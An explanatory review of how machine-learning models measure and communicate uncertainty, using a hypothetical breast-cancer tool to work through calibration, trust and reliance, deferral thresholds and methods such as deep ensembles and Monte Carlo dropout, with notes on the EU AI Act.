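# Uncertainty as a form of transparency: measuring, communicating and using model uncertainty with people

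## Why a model's uncertainty counts as transparency

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a patient has a disease, how many crimes a city will record, or which word should come next in a sentence. Transparency means giving relevant information about how the model works to the people who build it, use it or are affected by its results. Most research on transparency concerns explanations of why a model produced a particular output. Uncertainty is a different kind of information, about how likely the output is to be wrong or how far off it could be.

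Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that uncertainty estimates are themselves a form of transparency. They first distinguish procedural transparency, which is information about how developers built a model, from algorithmic transparency, which is information about how the finished model behaves. Procedural transparency includes the code, details of the training data, or a model card, which is a short document on a model's purpose and limits. A hospital could have all of this information about a diagnostic tool and still not know how to act on the tool's output for a particular patient.

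Researchers have tended to equate algorithmic transparency with explanations. Bhatt and colleagues want uncertainty estimates to complement those explanations.

### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation of a single prediction often lists the inputs that affected it most, such as a patient's age or a test result. The list can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong, and it can look the same whether the training data included thousands of similar patients or three. So a person may understand why a model made a prediction but have no way to judge whether the prediction is reliable. Bhatt and colleagues assert this without testing it, but later experiments on explanations support it.

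In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions with a model's help. An ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the explainability field that puts the number of clinicians at 457. Those explanations highlighted obviously irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* recounts.

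Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same among 240 people who judged used-car prices with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. Accuracy rose only because people more often followed a source that was usually right. The explanations described how the system had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people need some signal of how reliable the advice is.

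These results support the claim that explanations are not enough, but they do not show that an uncertainty estimate would have done better. A biased model can assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis, and a clinician who saw that probability might have been more misled.

People want to know how confident a model is. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about 13 transparency features. It calculated a gap for each feature by taking its average importance, on a scale of 0 to 100, and subtracting the percentage of people who said their AI tool offered it. The gap for indicators of confidence was 55 points among users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers, among the largest in every group. This measure is crude because ratings and percentages of people are different quantities,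 so the exact sizes mean little, but all three groups rated the feature as important and often could not find it.

### The breast-cancer tool

Bhatt and colleagues use one hypothetical example throughout their paper. A team has to build a tool that estimates a person's probability of breast cancer from their test results, family history and other characteristics. A cut-off then sorts people into high-risk and low-risk groups. Doctors will use the tool when they make a diagnosis, patients will use it to understand their diagnosis, and review boards will use it when they check doctors' decisions across many hospitals.

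What the tool computes for one patient is a **predictive distribution**: the probabilities it assigns to every possible outcome, say 85% cancer and 15% no cancer. The label "high risk" discards most of this. With a cut-off at 50%, a patient at 51% and a patient at 99% get the same label. When the outcome is a quantity, the distribution covers a whole range of values, and people usually shorten it to a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A forecast of 943 crimes in a city, give or take 10, is an example. (The paper calls this a confidence interval, a term that statisticians generally keep for estimates of things like averages.)

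Uncertainty has two sources that call for different remedies. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from noise or overlap in the data. Because a test is imperfect, two women can have identical results when only one of them has cancer. More records of the same test would not tell them apart, but a more reliable test might. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from not knowing which model fits. If the records include few young women, many models will fit the records equally well but give different answers for young women. More records of young women would rule out some of these models. The team may also have picked the wrong type of model, such as one that can only fit a straight line when the relationship is curved.

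Suppose the team trains ten versions of the tool on the same records. For a 60-year-old, all ten versions give a 50% chance of cancer. For a 28-year-old, five versions give 5% and five give 95%. The average is 50% for both women, but the 60-year-old's uncertainty is aleatoric, since all ten versions indicate that her measurements cannot settle the question. The 28-year-old's is largely epistemic, and her doctor would be wise not to rely on the tool. Most machine-learning models express only the aleatoric part, so a hospital that bought one of the ten versions might see 95% for the younger woman, with no sign that the figure was close to arbitrary.

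**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the patients to whom the tool gives an 80% probability of cancer should turn out to have it. This standard is demanding but not sufficient. If 1% of the women who come for screening have cancer, a tool that gives every woman a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers therefore check calibration together with accuracy, using several metrics.

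### Three uses and two conditions

The paper proposes that uncertainty can make models fairer, improve decisions and help people form trust.

Uncertainty estimates can improve fairness mainly by helping developers. If the cancer tool makes more errors for young women because there is little data on them, high epistemic uncertainty for that group can help the team notice the problem and decide which records to collect.

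The basic rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which requires the probability of each outcome and not just a predicted label. If *L*(*a*, *y*) is the loss from action *a* when the outcome is *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability of that outcome, the best action minimises the sum of *L*(*a*, *y*) × *p*(*y*) over all outcomes. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of cancer, and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/101, so the tool should report cancer whenever the probability is above about 1%.

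A hospital would more plausibly use deferral, which means passing a case to a person when the model is too uncertain. It might send a case to a doctor whenever the model's estimated chance of error exceeds 5%. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimate is. If it is too high, doctors spend their limited time on cases the model had right. If it is too low, patients get treatment they don't need or miss treatment they do need.

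The argument therefore depends on good calibration, because a poorly calibrated estimate gives people false information, which is not transparency. The used-car experiment illustrates the harm. The system judged each car once from photographs and once from its specifications, and some participants could see both judgements. Agreement between the judgements had no bearing on whether the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had fixed accuracy at 75% either way. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation. They overruled wrong advice 25.0% of the time when they could see that the judgements agreed, compared with 37.5% when they could not.

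Uncertainty must also be communicated well to count as transparency. In the paper's example, a tool predicts the stage of a patient's cancer and shows a 95% interval. The intervals are so wide that many healthy patients' ranges include early-stage cancer, and doctors, finding the tool too vague to be useful, start to override it every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a range covering the middle half of the distribution might have worked better. This range looks more precise, but doctors would have to know that it misses the truth in about half of all cases.

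### How people come to trust a system

The paper draws on research about autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines to link uncertainty and trust. Its main source is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Lee and See adapted a well-known account of trust between people, in which trust rests on the other person's ability, integrity and benevolence. For a machine, ability becomes competence at the task, and integrity becomes predictability, meaning that the machine operates in a way the user can understand and accept. Because a machine has no intentions, benevolence becomes the intentions of its designers. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that uncertainty estimates affect all three. Very large uncertainty may make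 a tool look incompetent, uncertainty that users cannot understand may make it seem erratic, and omitting or misstating uncertainty may make its developers look dishonest.

People can also come to trust a system by different routes. On the analytic route, they weigh evidence about the system, and detailed probabilities can help them. On the heuristic route, they rely on feeling and quick cues, usually because they lack the time or training for analysis. Lee and See describe a third, analogical route, on which people judge a machine by its category or reputation, and argue that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. If they are right, a carefully calibrated "70%" may affect trust for reasons that have little to do with its value. Seeing any number at all will lead some users to think the developers are honest and others to think the tool is poor.

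Bhatt and colleagues want people to have appropriate trust in a model, not simply more trust, and they take from the same literature two ways to judge how well trust fits a system. Calibration of trust (different from calibration of probabilities) is how well a person's trust in a system matches its capability. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution of trust is how finely a person's trust separates the cases a model handles well from those it handles badly. Suppose the cancer tool is right for 95% of older women and 65% of younger women, and a doctor trusts it equally for everyone, at a level that suits its overall accuracy. Her trust is well calibrated but has no resolution. A single accuracy figure could correct overtrust, but only information that varies from patient to patient can improve resolution. This may be the best reason to report uncertainty case by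 case.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas **reliance** is acting on its output. Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it, but trust doesn't always lead to action. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

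How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

Good decisions depend on **appropriate reliance**, which means accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and found no agreed method. Ten studies looked only at whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This method counts a doctor as relying well on the tool even if they had already settled on the right diagnosis before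 seeing the tool agree. Another ten recorded people's own answers before showing the advice, and counted the cases where the two differed. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence had made the final decision better or worse.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that are possible when a person's first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right:

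| First answer | Advice | Person keeps first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The two scores are the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person kept their own answer, and the share of cases with right advice in which the person switched to it. Ideally both equal 1. Someone who always follows the machine's advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and might well report high trust in a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis therefore warn against treating trust ratings as evidence of appropriate reliance.

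### What the paper left open

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* is an interdisciplinary review of work on machine learning, visualization, design, decision-making and fairness, and it reports no experiment. Its wording on trust is inconsistent. In a summary box, Bhatt and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates can enhance transparency "by ensuring trust formation", but the text it summarises, which is the better guide, leaves how people process such estimates and what feelings they provoke as open questions. Evidence that uncertainty improves decisions was also limited. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study by Stowers and colleagues in which it helped people who operate unmanned vehicles, but they caution that the result might not apply to other tasks.

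Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged other gaps. Psychologists had mostly studied decisions about discrete outcomes, such as whether it will rain, and knew much less about how people read a range around a quantity. Machine-learning researchers had no widely accepted way to measure calibration for predictions of quantities. It was also unclear how seeing a model's uncertainty would affect people's view of its fairness. The paper discusses the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at length, but Bhatt and colleagues knew of little evidence on how decision-makers use it. There was little to show, for example, whether a doctor would treat the 60-year-old and the 28-year-old differently after learning why each prediction was 50%.

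## Deciding what the uncertainty is for

An estimate of uncertainty is useful when it can change what someone does. Before a team decides how to measure or display uncertainty, it needs to know who will act on the estimate, what they can do, how bad each mistake would be and how much time they have. These answers differ between users of the breast-cancer tool.

### Asking users first

Bhatt and colleagues recommend two kinds of user research. Discovery research identifies what problem needs solving and for whom, ideally before anyone builds a solution. Evaluative research tests how well a solution works for real users. Researchers can do either with interviews, diaries, observation at work or trials of a prototype, depending on cost and on how easily they can reach users. In a hospital, discovery research might show that doctors seldom struggle to interpret a test result but often struggle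 to decide who should get the next biopsy appointment. Those doctors would need a reliable ordering of patients more than a detailed interval for each one.

Bhatt and colleagues cite field research by Yang and colleagues on a healthcare tool that did well in laboratory tests but that clinicians rejected in practice. The clinicians saw little need for it, did not trust its output and found it hard to use where they worked. Better uncertainty estimates might have increased their trust, but would not have given them a reason to want the tool. Because laboratory results may not hold in practice, Bhatt and colleagues advise teams to treat published findings about uncertainty displays as hypotheses and test them on real users doing their normal work. The evidence for this advice is mostly individual cases like this one, not comparisons between teams that did and did not do user research.

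A doctor often has little time and a lot at stake. She needs to know the probability for the patient in front of her and whether another test could settle the diagnosis. A patient trying to understand a diagnosis may need to know what the probability means and what choices are available. An engineer trying to improve the model has little use for one patient's probability, but knowing where epistemic uncertainty is high would show him which records to collect.

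A board that reviews a doctor's diagnosis needs a record of the probabilities the doctor saw at the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin. The visible features make melanoma the most likely diagnosis, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor's judgement was still reasonable given what she could know, but a board that looked only at the outcome would fault her for it.

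Doctors also differ in how well they understand statistics, how willing they are to trust such tools and how much time they have. The hospital matters too, because it has its own way of calculating risk and may decide centrally which probabilities call for action. Researchers who interview only individual doctors could miss this.

### From a probability to an action

The expected-loss rule turns a probability into an action. With losses of 100 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, the tool should report cancer when its probability, *p*, is above 1/101, or about 1%. More generally, if the loss is *M* for a missed cancer and *F* for a false alarm, the cut-off is *F*/(*F* + *M*). These losses are value judgements, so they can't be estimated from patient data. A patient who dreads unnecessary treatment might consider a missed cancer only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so her cut-off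 would be 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the tool gives her only the label "high risk", the developers have imposed their value judgements on her. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a calibrated probability lets people weigh the errors for themselves.

Most users have more than two options. The doctor who examines the skin photograph could send the patient straight to a specialist, or gather more evidence before she decides. Hullman and colleagues treat such a delay as one more action with a cost of its own, and deferral fits into the rule in the same way. Suppose that referring a patient to a doctor costs 0.3, in units where a false alarm costs 1, and that the doctor is always right. The expected losses for four patients are then:

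| Probability of cancer | Report "healthy" | Refer to a doctor | Report "cancer" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.998 | Report "healthy" |
| 0.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.994 | Refer |
| 30% | 30 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Refer |
| 80% | 80 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Report "cancer" |

Referral is better than a report of "healthy" when 100*p* is greater than 0.3, or *p* is above 0.3%. It is better than a report of "cancer" when 1 − *p* is greater than 0.3, or *p* is below 70%. So the tool should refer everyone whose probability of cancer is between 0.3% and 70%. If doctors are busier and the loss from a referral is 0.6, the range shrinks to between 0.6% and 40%. If the loss is above about 0.99, referral is never the best action.

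The best range for referral depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor is always right. If she instead misses 10% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy women, a referral has an expected loss of 0.3 + 10*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), and referral is best only when the probability of cancer is between about 0.4% and 5.9%. A woman with a 30% probability of cancer then has a 3% chance of having a cancer that the doctor misses, which alone adds 3 to the expected loss of referring her. Reporting "cancer" straight away has an expected loss of only 0.7. This calculation assumes that the doctor ignores the tool's probability, and a doctor who used it well would make fewer mistakes. Even so, a hospital cannot set sensible limits for deferral without some idea of how accurate its doctors are on the cases they would receive. Deferral can also help some groups of patients more than others,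 even when the overall limits are right.

Two simpler approaches in Bhatt and colleagues' paper work badly when one error is so much worse than the other. One is to refer a case whenever the estimated chance of error is above 5%. With an ordinary 50% cut-off, the tool labels a woman with a 4% probability of cancer as healthy, and she never sees a doctor. The expected loss from that label is 4, about 13 times the loss from a referral. A 5% limit would suit a problem in which both errors caused the same loss and a referral caused a twentieth as much.

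The other approach bases referral on a single measure of how uncertain the tool is, regardless of which outcome is more likely. An example is entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally probable and falls as one becomes more certain. With two outcomes, probabilities of 1% and 99% have the same entropy. Under the costs in the table, however, the woman at 1% should see a doctor and the woman at 99% should get a report of "cancer", so a referral system for this problem needs the probability itself.

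The thresholds also show where the probabilities have to be accurate. If the tool gives 95% to patients who really have an 80% chance of cancer, the best action doesn't change. If it gives 0.2% to patients who really have a 0.6% chance, it clears them all when it should refer them, and the expected loss from clearing each one is twice the cost of a referral. The second error is much smaller in percentage points, and an average over all patients could easily hide it.

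Users may not follow the rule even when they accept the costs. Bhatt and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's tolerance for uncertainty falls faster than the stakes rise. A doctor may therefore refer more patients than she would by following the rule, though it would take evaluative research to find out.

### When the user knows something the model does not

The discussion so far has assumed that the tool's probability reflects everything anyone knows about the patient. Hullman and colleagues argue that much of the case for showing people a model's uncertainty depends on this assumption, and that writers on the subject rarely state it. They cite Bhatt and colleagues' paper as an example.

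If the doctor has no more information than the model, she can safely rely on a calibrated probability. In many studies of this situation, people tended to do worse on average than statistical models when the new cases resembled those used to build the model. Hullman and colleagues conclude that full automation should then give the best decisions. A hospital might still keep a doctor in charge for liability reasons, and the aim of showing her the probability would be to persuade her to follow the model.

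Hospitals usually hope that the doctor will add something, though. **Private information** is what the decision-maker knows about a case and the model does not. A doctor talking to a patient may notice things that never enter the record, as a judge may notice whether a defendant shows remorse. Hullman and colleagues call the value of such impressions speculative. But if the doctor does have useful private information, even a perfectly calibrated probability from the model can lead her to the wrong action.

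Suppose the tool gives a woman a 0.2% probability of cancer, so the best action is to report "healthy". Her doctor then finds a lump that is not in the records. Such a lump is 20 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it, and this evidence is independent of everything the tool used. A probability of 0.2% means odds of 1 to 499. By Bayes' rule, the doctor should multiply these odds by 20, which gives 20 to 499, or a probability of 20/519, about 3.9%. That is well inside the range for referral, and it would be high enough to report cancer if the only choices were to report "healthy" or "cancer".

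A calibration check would reveal no mistake in the tool. If it gives 0.2% to 100,000 women, and 200 of them have cancer, its probability matches the outcome. Suppose 40% of the women with cancer and 2% of the others have such a lump. Doctors will then find a lump in 80 women with cancer and 1,996 without. About 3.9% of the women with a lump have cancer, compared with 0.12% of the rest. Clearing all 100,000 women would miss 200 cancers, for a total loss of 20,000. Referring those with a lump to a doctor who is always right would catch 80 of the cancers and cut the total loss by more than a third, to about 12,600.

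The combined figure of 3.9% depends heavily on the evidence being independent. If the tool has already processed a scan that shows the lump, its 0.2% partly reflects the lump, and the doctor would count the same evidence twice. Given the scan, the finding might be only twice as likely with cancer as without it, which would raise the probability to just 0.4%. The best action would still change from a report of "healthy" to a referral, but only barely. The doctor usually can't tell how much of her evidence the tool has already used, so she can't reliably do this calculation in her head. A list of the tool's inputs would help her see which evidence it lacks, but not how much weight it gives to the evidence it uses.

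The objection is partly unfair to Bhatt and colleagues, who write that uncertainty should help people combine a system's output with their own judgement, and so clearly expect that judgement to be worth using. But they do not explain how users should combine the two, and good calibration, which they make a condition of transparency, does not solve that problem.

Deferral, or sending difficult cases to a doctor, makes most sense if she has information or skill that the model lacks. The probability on her screen then doesn't account for everything she knows about the case. And if the tool automatically clears a patient at a probability of 0.2%, no doctor examines the patient or finds the lump.

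Hullman and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate predictions jointly to the human's judgement and the model's. Let *h* be the doctor's own probability of cancer, *m* the model's, and *q* a new, combined probability. The requirement is that

Pr(cancer | *h*, *m*, *q*) = *q*.

Among all patients with the same doctor's estimate, model prediction and combined prediction, the proportion with cancer should equal the combined prediction. Suppose the doctor estimates a 10% chance of cancer and the model predicts 0.2%. If 4% of past patients with that pair of estimates had cancer, the combined prediction is 4%. The doctor does not have to be well calibrated. If doctors who say 10% tend to overestimate the risk, the past outcomes correct for it. The outcomes also reflect any overlap in the evidence behind the two estimates, so nobody has to work out that overlap separately.

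Calibrating to all the information behind the two judgements would in principle be even better, but Hullman and colleagues consider this less realistic when the information is complex, as it is with images. Using only the two probabilities makes the problem manageable but loses detail. If one doctor says 10% because of a lump and another says 10% because of a family history, the method would treat the two cases alike.

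Even the simpler version needs data that few hospitals routinely collect. Doctors would have to record a probability for each patient before they saw the tool's. The hospital would have to find out who had cancer, including among the women it sent home, or it would learn only about the patients whom someone already suspected of having it. Estimating a cancer rate of 0.3% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 11,500 patients. The hospital would need that many for every combination of judgements close to the referral limit. Problems with many possible answers are harder still, because the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of answers.

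A hospital can first check whether its doctors have useful private information. It can take patients to whom the tool gave similar probabilities and see whether the doctors' independent judgements still separate those with cancer from those without. If they do, the doctors should not simply follow the displayed probability. Otherwise, combining the doctors' judgements with the tool's would gain little, and doctors would do better to follow the tool. Hullman and colleagues note that organisations had few methods for checking this until very recently. They also use the expected-loss rule to calculate the most that a given piece of information could improve decisions, which gives researchers a benchmark for testing displays.

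### What the law requires

The main articles on transparency and accuracy in the European Union's AI Act do not explicitly require a system to report its uncertainty about each case. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and use the output appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. *Article 15*, also from the Commission, repeats the duty to declare accuracy. Neither article applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment extending the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*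 (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The industry association MedTech Europe confirms that the later date covers medical technologies. However, another law firm, Osborne Clarke, explains that a pending proposal would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules. A diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device already has to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which requires devices to achieve the performance their manufacturers intended and obliges manufacturers to consider the knowledge,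 training and working environment of the people who will use them. The manufacturer of the breast-cancer tool would thus have a legal reason to do some of the user research that Bhatt and colleagues recommend, whether or not it chose to display uncertainty.

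## Measuring and checking uncertainty in predictive models

The decision rules for the breast-cancer tool all start from a probability, so they are only as reliable as that probability. A developer has to make the model produce the probability and then check it against what happened to real patients.

### What a single model provides

Most classifiers already produce numbers that look like probabilities. A neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple adjustable calculations, ends with a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *z*ᵢ is the score for answer *i*, its probability is

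*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If a patient's scores are 3 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer", softmax converts them to a 95% probability of cancer. Scores of 1 and 0 give 73%. Hullman and colleagues point out that nothing in this step makes the probabilities match real frequencies. A large network can fit its training records almost perfectly, which pushes its scores to extremes that may not be justified for new patients.

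A model that predicts a quantity needs a noise model, which describes how far outcomes scatter around the prediction. The simplest version assumes the same scatter for every case. A more flexible one has two outputs for each case, a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that a crime forecast can be more precise for an ordinary month than for a month with a large festival. Developers usually train such a model to minimise the average of

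(*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ log *σ*²,

where *y* is the actual outcome. A large variance makes errors cost less in the first term, and the second term keeps the variance from growing without limit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods, warn of a side effect. Cases with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean, so a region that the model fits badly can stay that way and pass for a noisy one. Newer versions of the formula reduce this problem.

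Softmax outputs and noise models come from one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so they express aleatoric uncertainty at best.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides every score by the same number, *T*, before the softmax step. With *T* = 2, the 95% above becomes 82% and the 73% becomes 62%. Developers choose the *T* that gives the highest probability to the actual outcomes in a set of cases kept out of training. With two possible answers, the order of the patients by probability stays the same. The method can correct general overconfidence, but it can't give the 60-year-old and the 28-year-old different probabilities if their scores are equal.

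### Averaging over many models

To capture epistemic uncertainty, a method has to consider more than one model. The Bayesian approach does this with probability theory. It starts with a prior, *p*(*w*), which is a probability for every possible setting of the weights *w*, and uses the records *D* to update it:

*p*(*w* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*).

Settings that explain the records well gain probability. The prediction for a new patient *x* then averages over all of them:

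*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

Where plausible settings disagree about a patient, the average moves towards the middle, and the amount of disagreement measures the epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many settings of the weights in proportion to their probability, and is the most accurate method but also the slowest. Variational inference fits a simple bell-shaped distribution around one good setting and roughly doubles the number of values to learn. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network, then runs it many times on the same patient, switching off random parts of the network each time. Researchers use the spread of the answers to approximate the effect of uncertainty about the weights.

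A deep ensemble is simpler. The developer trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The ten versions of the cancer tool that disagreed about the 28-year-old are an ensemble of this kind. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, deep ensembles work well because networks with different starting points tend to reach quite different solutions, while dropout and variational inference mostly explore small variations on one solution.

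Some methods try to get the same benefit from a single network. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the network to represent very different patients differently, and its last layer gives less certain predictions the more a patient differs from those in the training records.

Gillis and Trappenberg compare the computing resources these methods use, as multiples of what a single network uses, and rate how well each method detects unfamiliar inputs. "High" means about as well as a deep ensemble, and "medium" means better than plain softmax but worse than an ensemble.

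| Method | Uncertainty captured | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Detects unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or noise model | Aleatoric | 1 | 1 | Baseline |
| Temperature scaling | Rescales the probabilities | 1, plus a quick fit | 1 | Not rated |
| MCMC | Both kinds | Very high | 1 per sample | Medium |
| Variational inference | Both kinds | 2 | 1 per sample | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Both kinds | 1 | 1 per sample | Medium |
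| SNGP | Both kinds | Slightly over 1 | 1 | Medium to high |
| Deep ensemble of five | Both kinds | 5 | 5 | High |

The ratings are rough because they combine studies that used different data and networks. Gillis and Trappenberg add that ensembles have a smaller advantage when developers calibrate each member first, and that some of the advantage comes from using five times as much computing.

Ensembles can also perform worse than Monte Carlo dropout. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to imitate a slow simulation of a car bumper hitting a barrier. Each method produced a band of two standard deviations around the predicted movement of one point, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Dropout's bands contained it at every time step in all five test runs, while the bands from a ten-member ensemble were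 too narrow. Dropout also took about 2.6 hours to train, while the ensemble took ten hours on a faster chip. Five runs of one simulation are little evidence, and dropout's bands were somewhat too wide, since they should have missed the true value about 5% of the time but never did. Still, the result is a reason for a team to test an ensemble on its own problem before committing to one.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 17 methods. The correct uncertainty is unknown for real data, so Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions of functions with known noise. This let them calculate the correct uncertainty for every case. They then measured the rank correlation between the correct values and each method's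 estimates, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. A version of SNGP and a related method, the variational latent Gaussian process, did best on both. The study covers only predictions of quantities, so the methods may rank differently for classifiers.

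For all 17 methods, the epistemic estimate tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the likely error of the model's own prediction. This weakness is easy to explain for methods based on disagreement. If every member of an ensemble can only fit straight lines and the true relationship is curved, their predictions may be close together and all wrong.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

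Once there are several members, a developer can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The usual formula for classifiers uses entropy, which for probabilities *p*ₖ is

*H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

With two outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for an even chance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

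epistemic = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction).

This remainder is called the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much, on average, someone would learn about which member is right from seeing the outcome.

Take two ensembles of two members that both average 50%. In one, both members give 50%. In the other, one gives 90% and the other 10%. The total is 1 bit in both cases:

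| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For predicted quantities, aleatoric uncertainty is measured as the average of the ensemble members' variances, and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of their means. Suppose two models forecast 933 and 953 crimes, each with a standard deviation of 10. The aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 100, for a total of 200. The combined forecast is 943 with a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than either model's.

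Variance also works for classifiers. For a probability *p*, the aleatoric part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across ensemble members, and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* between them. The 90% and 10% ensemble has an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16, so disagreement makes up 64% of its total uncertainty, compared with 53% when measured by entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favors variance over mutual information because mutual information lacks some properties that a measure of ignorance should have, such as being highest when ignorance is complete.

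### Whether the two parts can be separated

The formulas always return two numbers. A growing group of researchers doubts that these numbers measure two different things.

One reason is that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method. Ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, which naturally produces some correlation, but they estimated that this accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking the distinction, adds that aleatoric estimates have proved about as good as epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, even though epistemic estimates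 are the ones meant to do this.

Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, have since qualified this finding. In their generated data, the correct aleatoric values and the correct spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between a deep ensemble's two estimates was 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the correct values. Other methods did worse, and one produced two estimates that gave exactly the same ranking. However, the data were small tables of numbers, so the result doesn't show that the problem on ImageNet has gone away.

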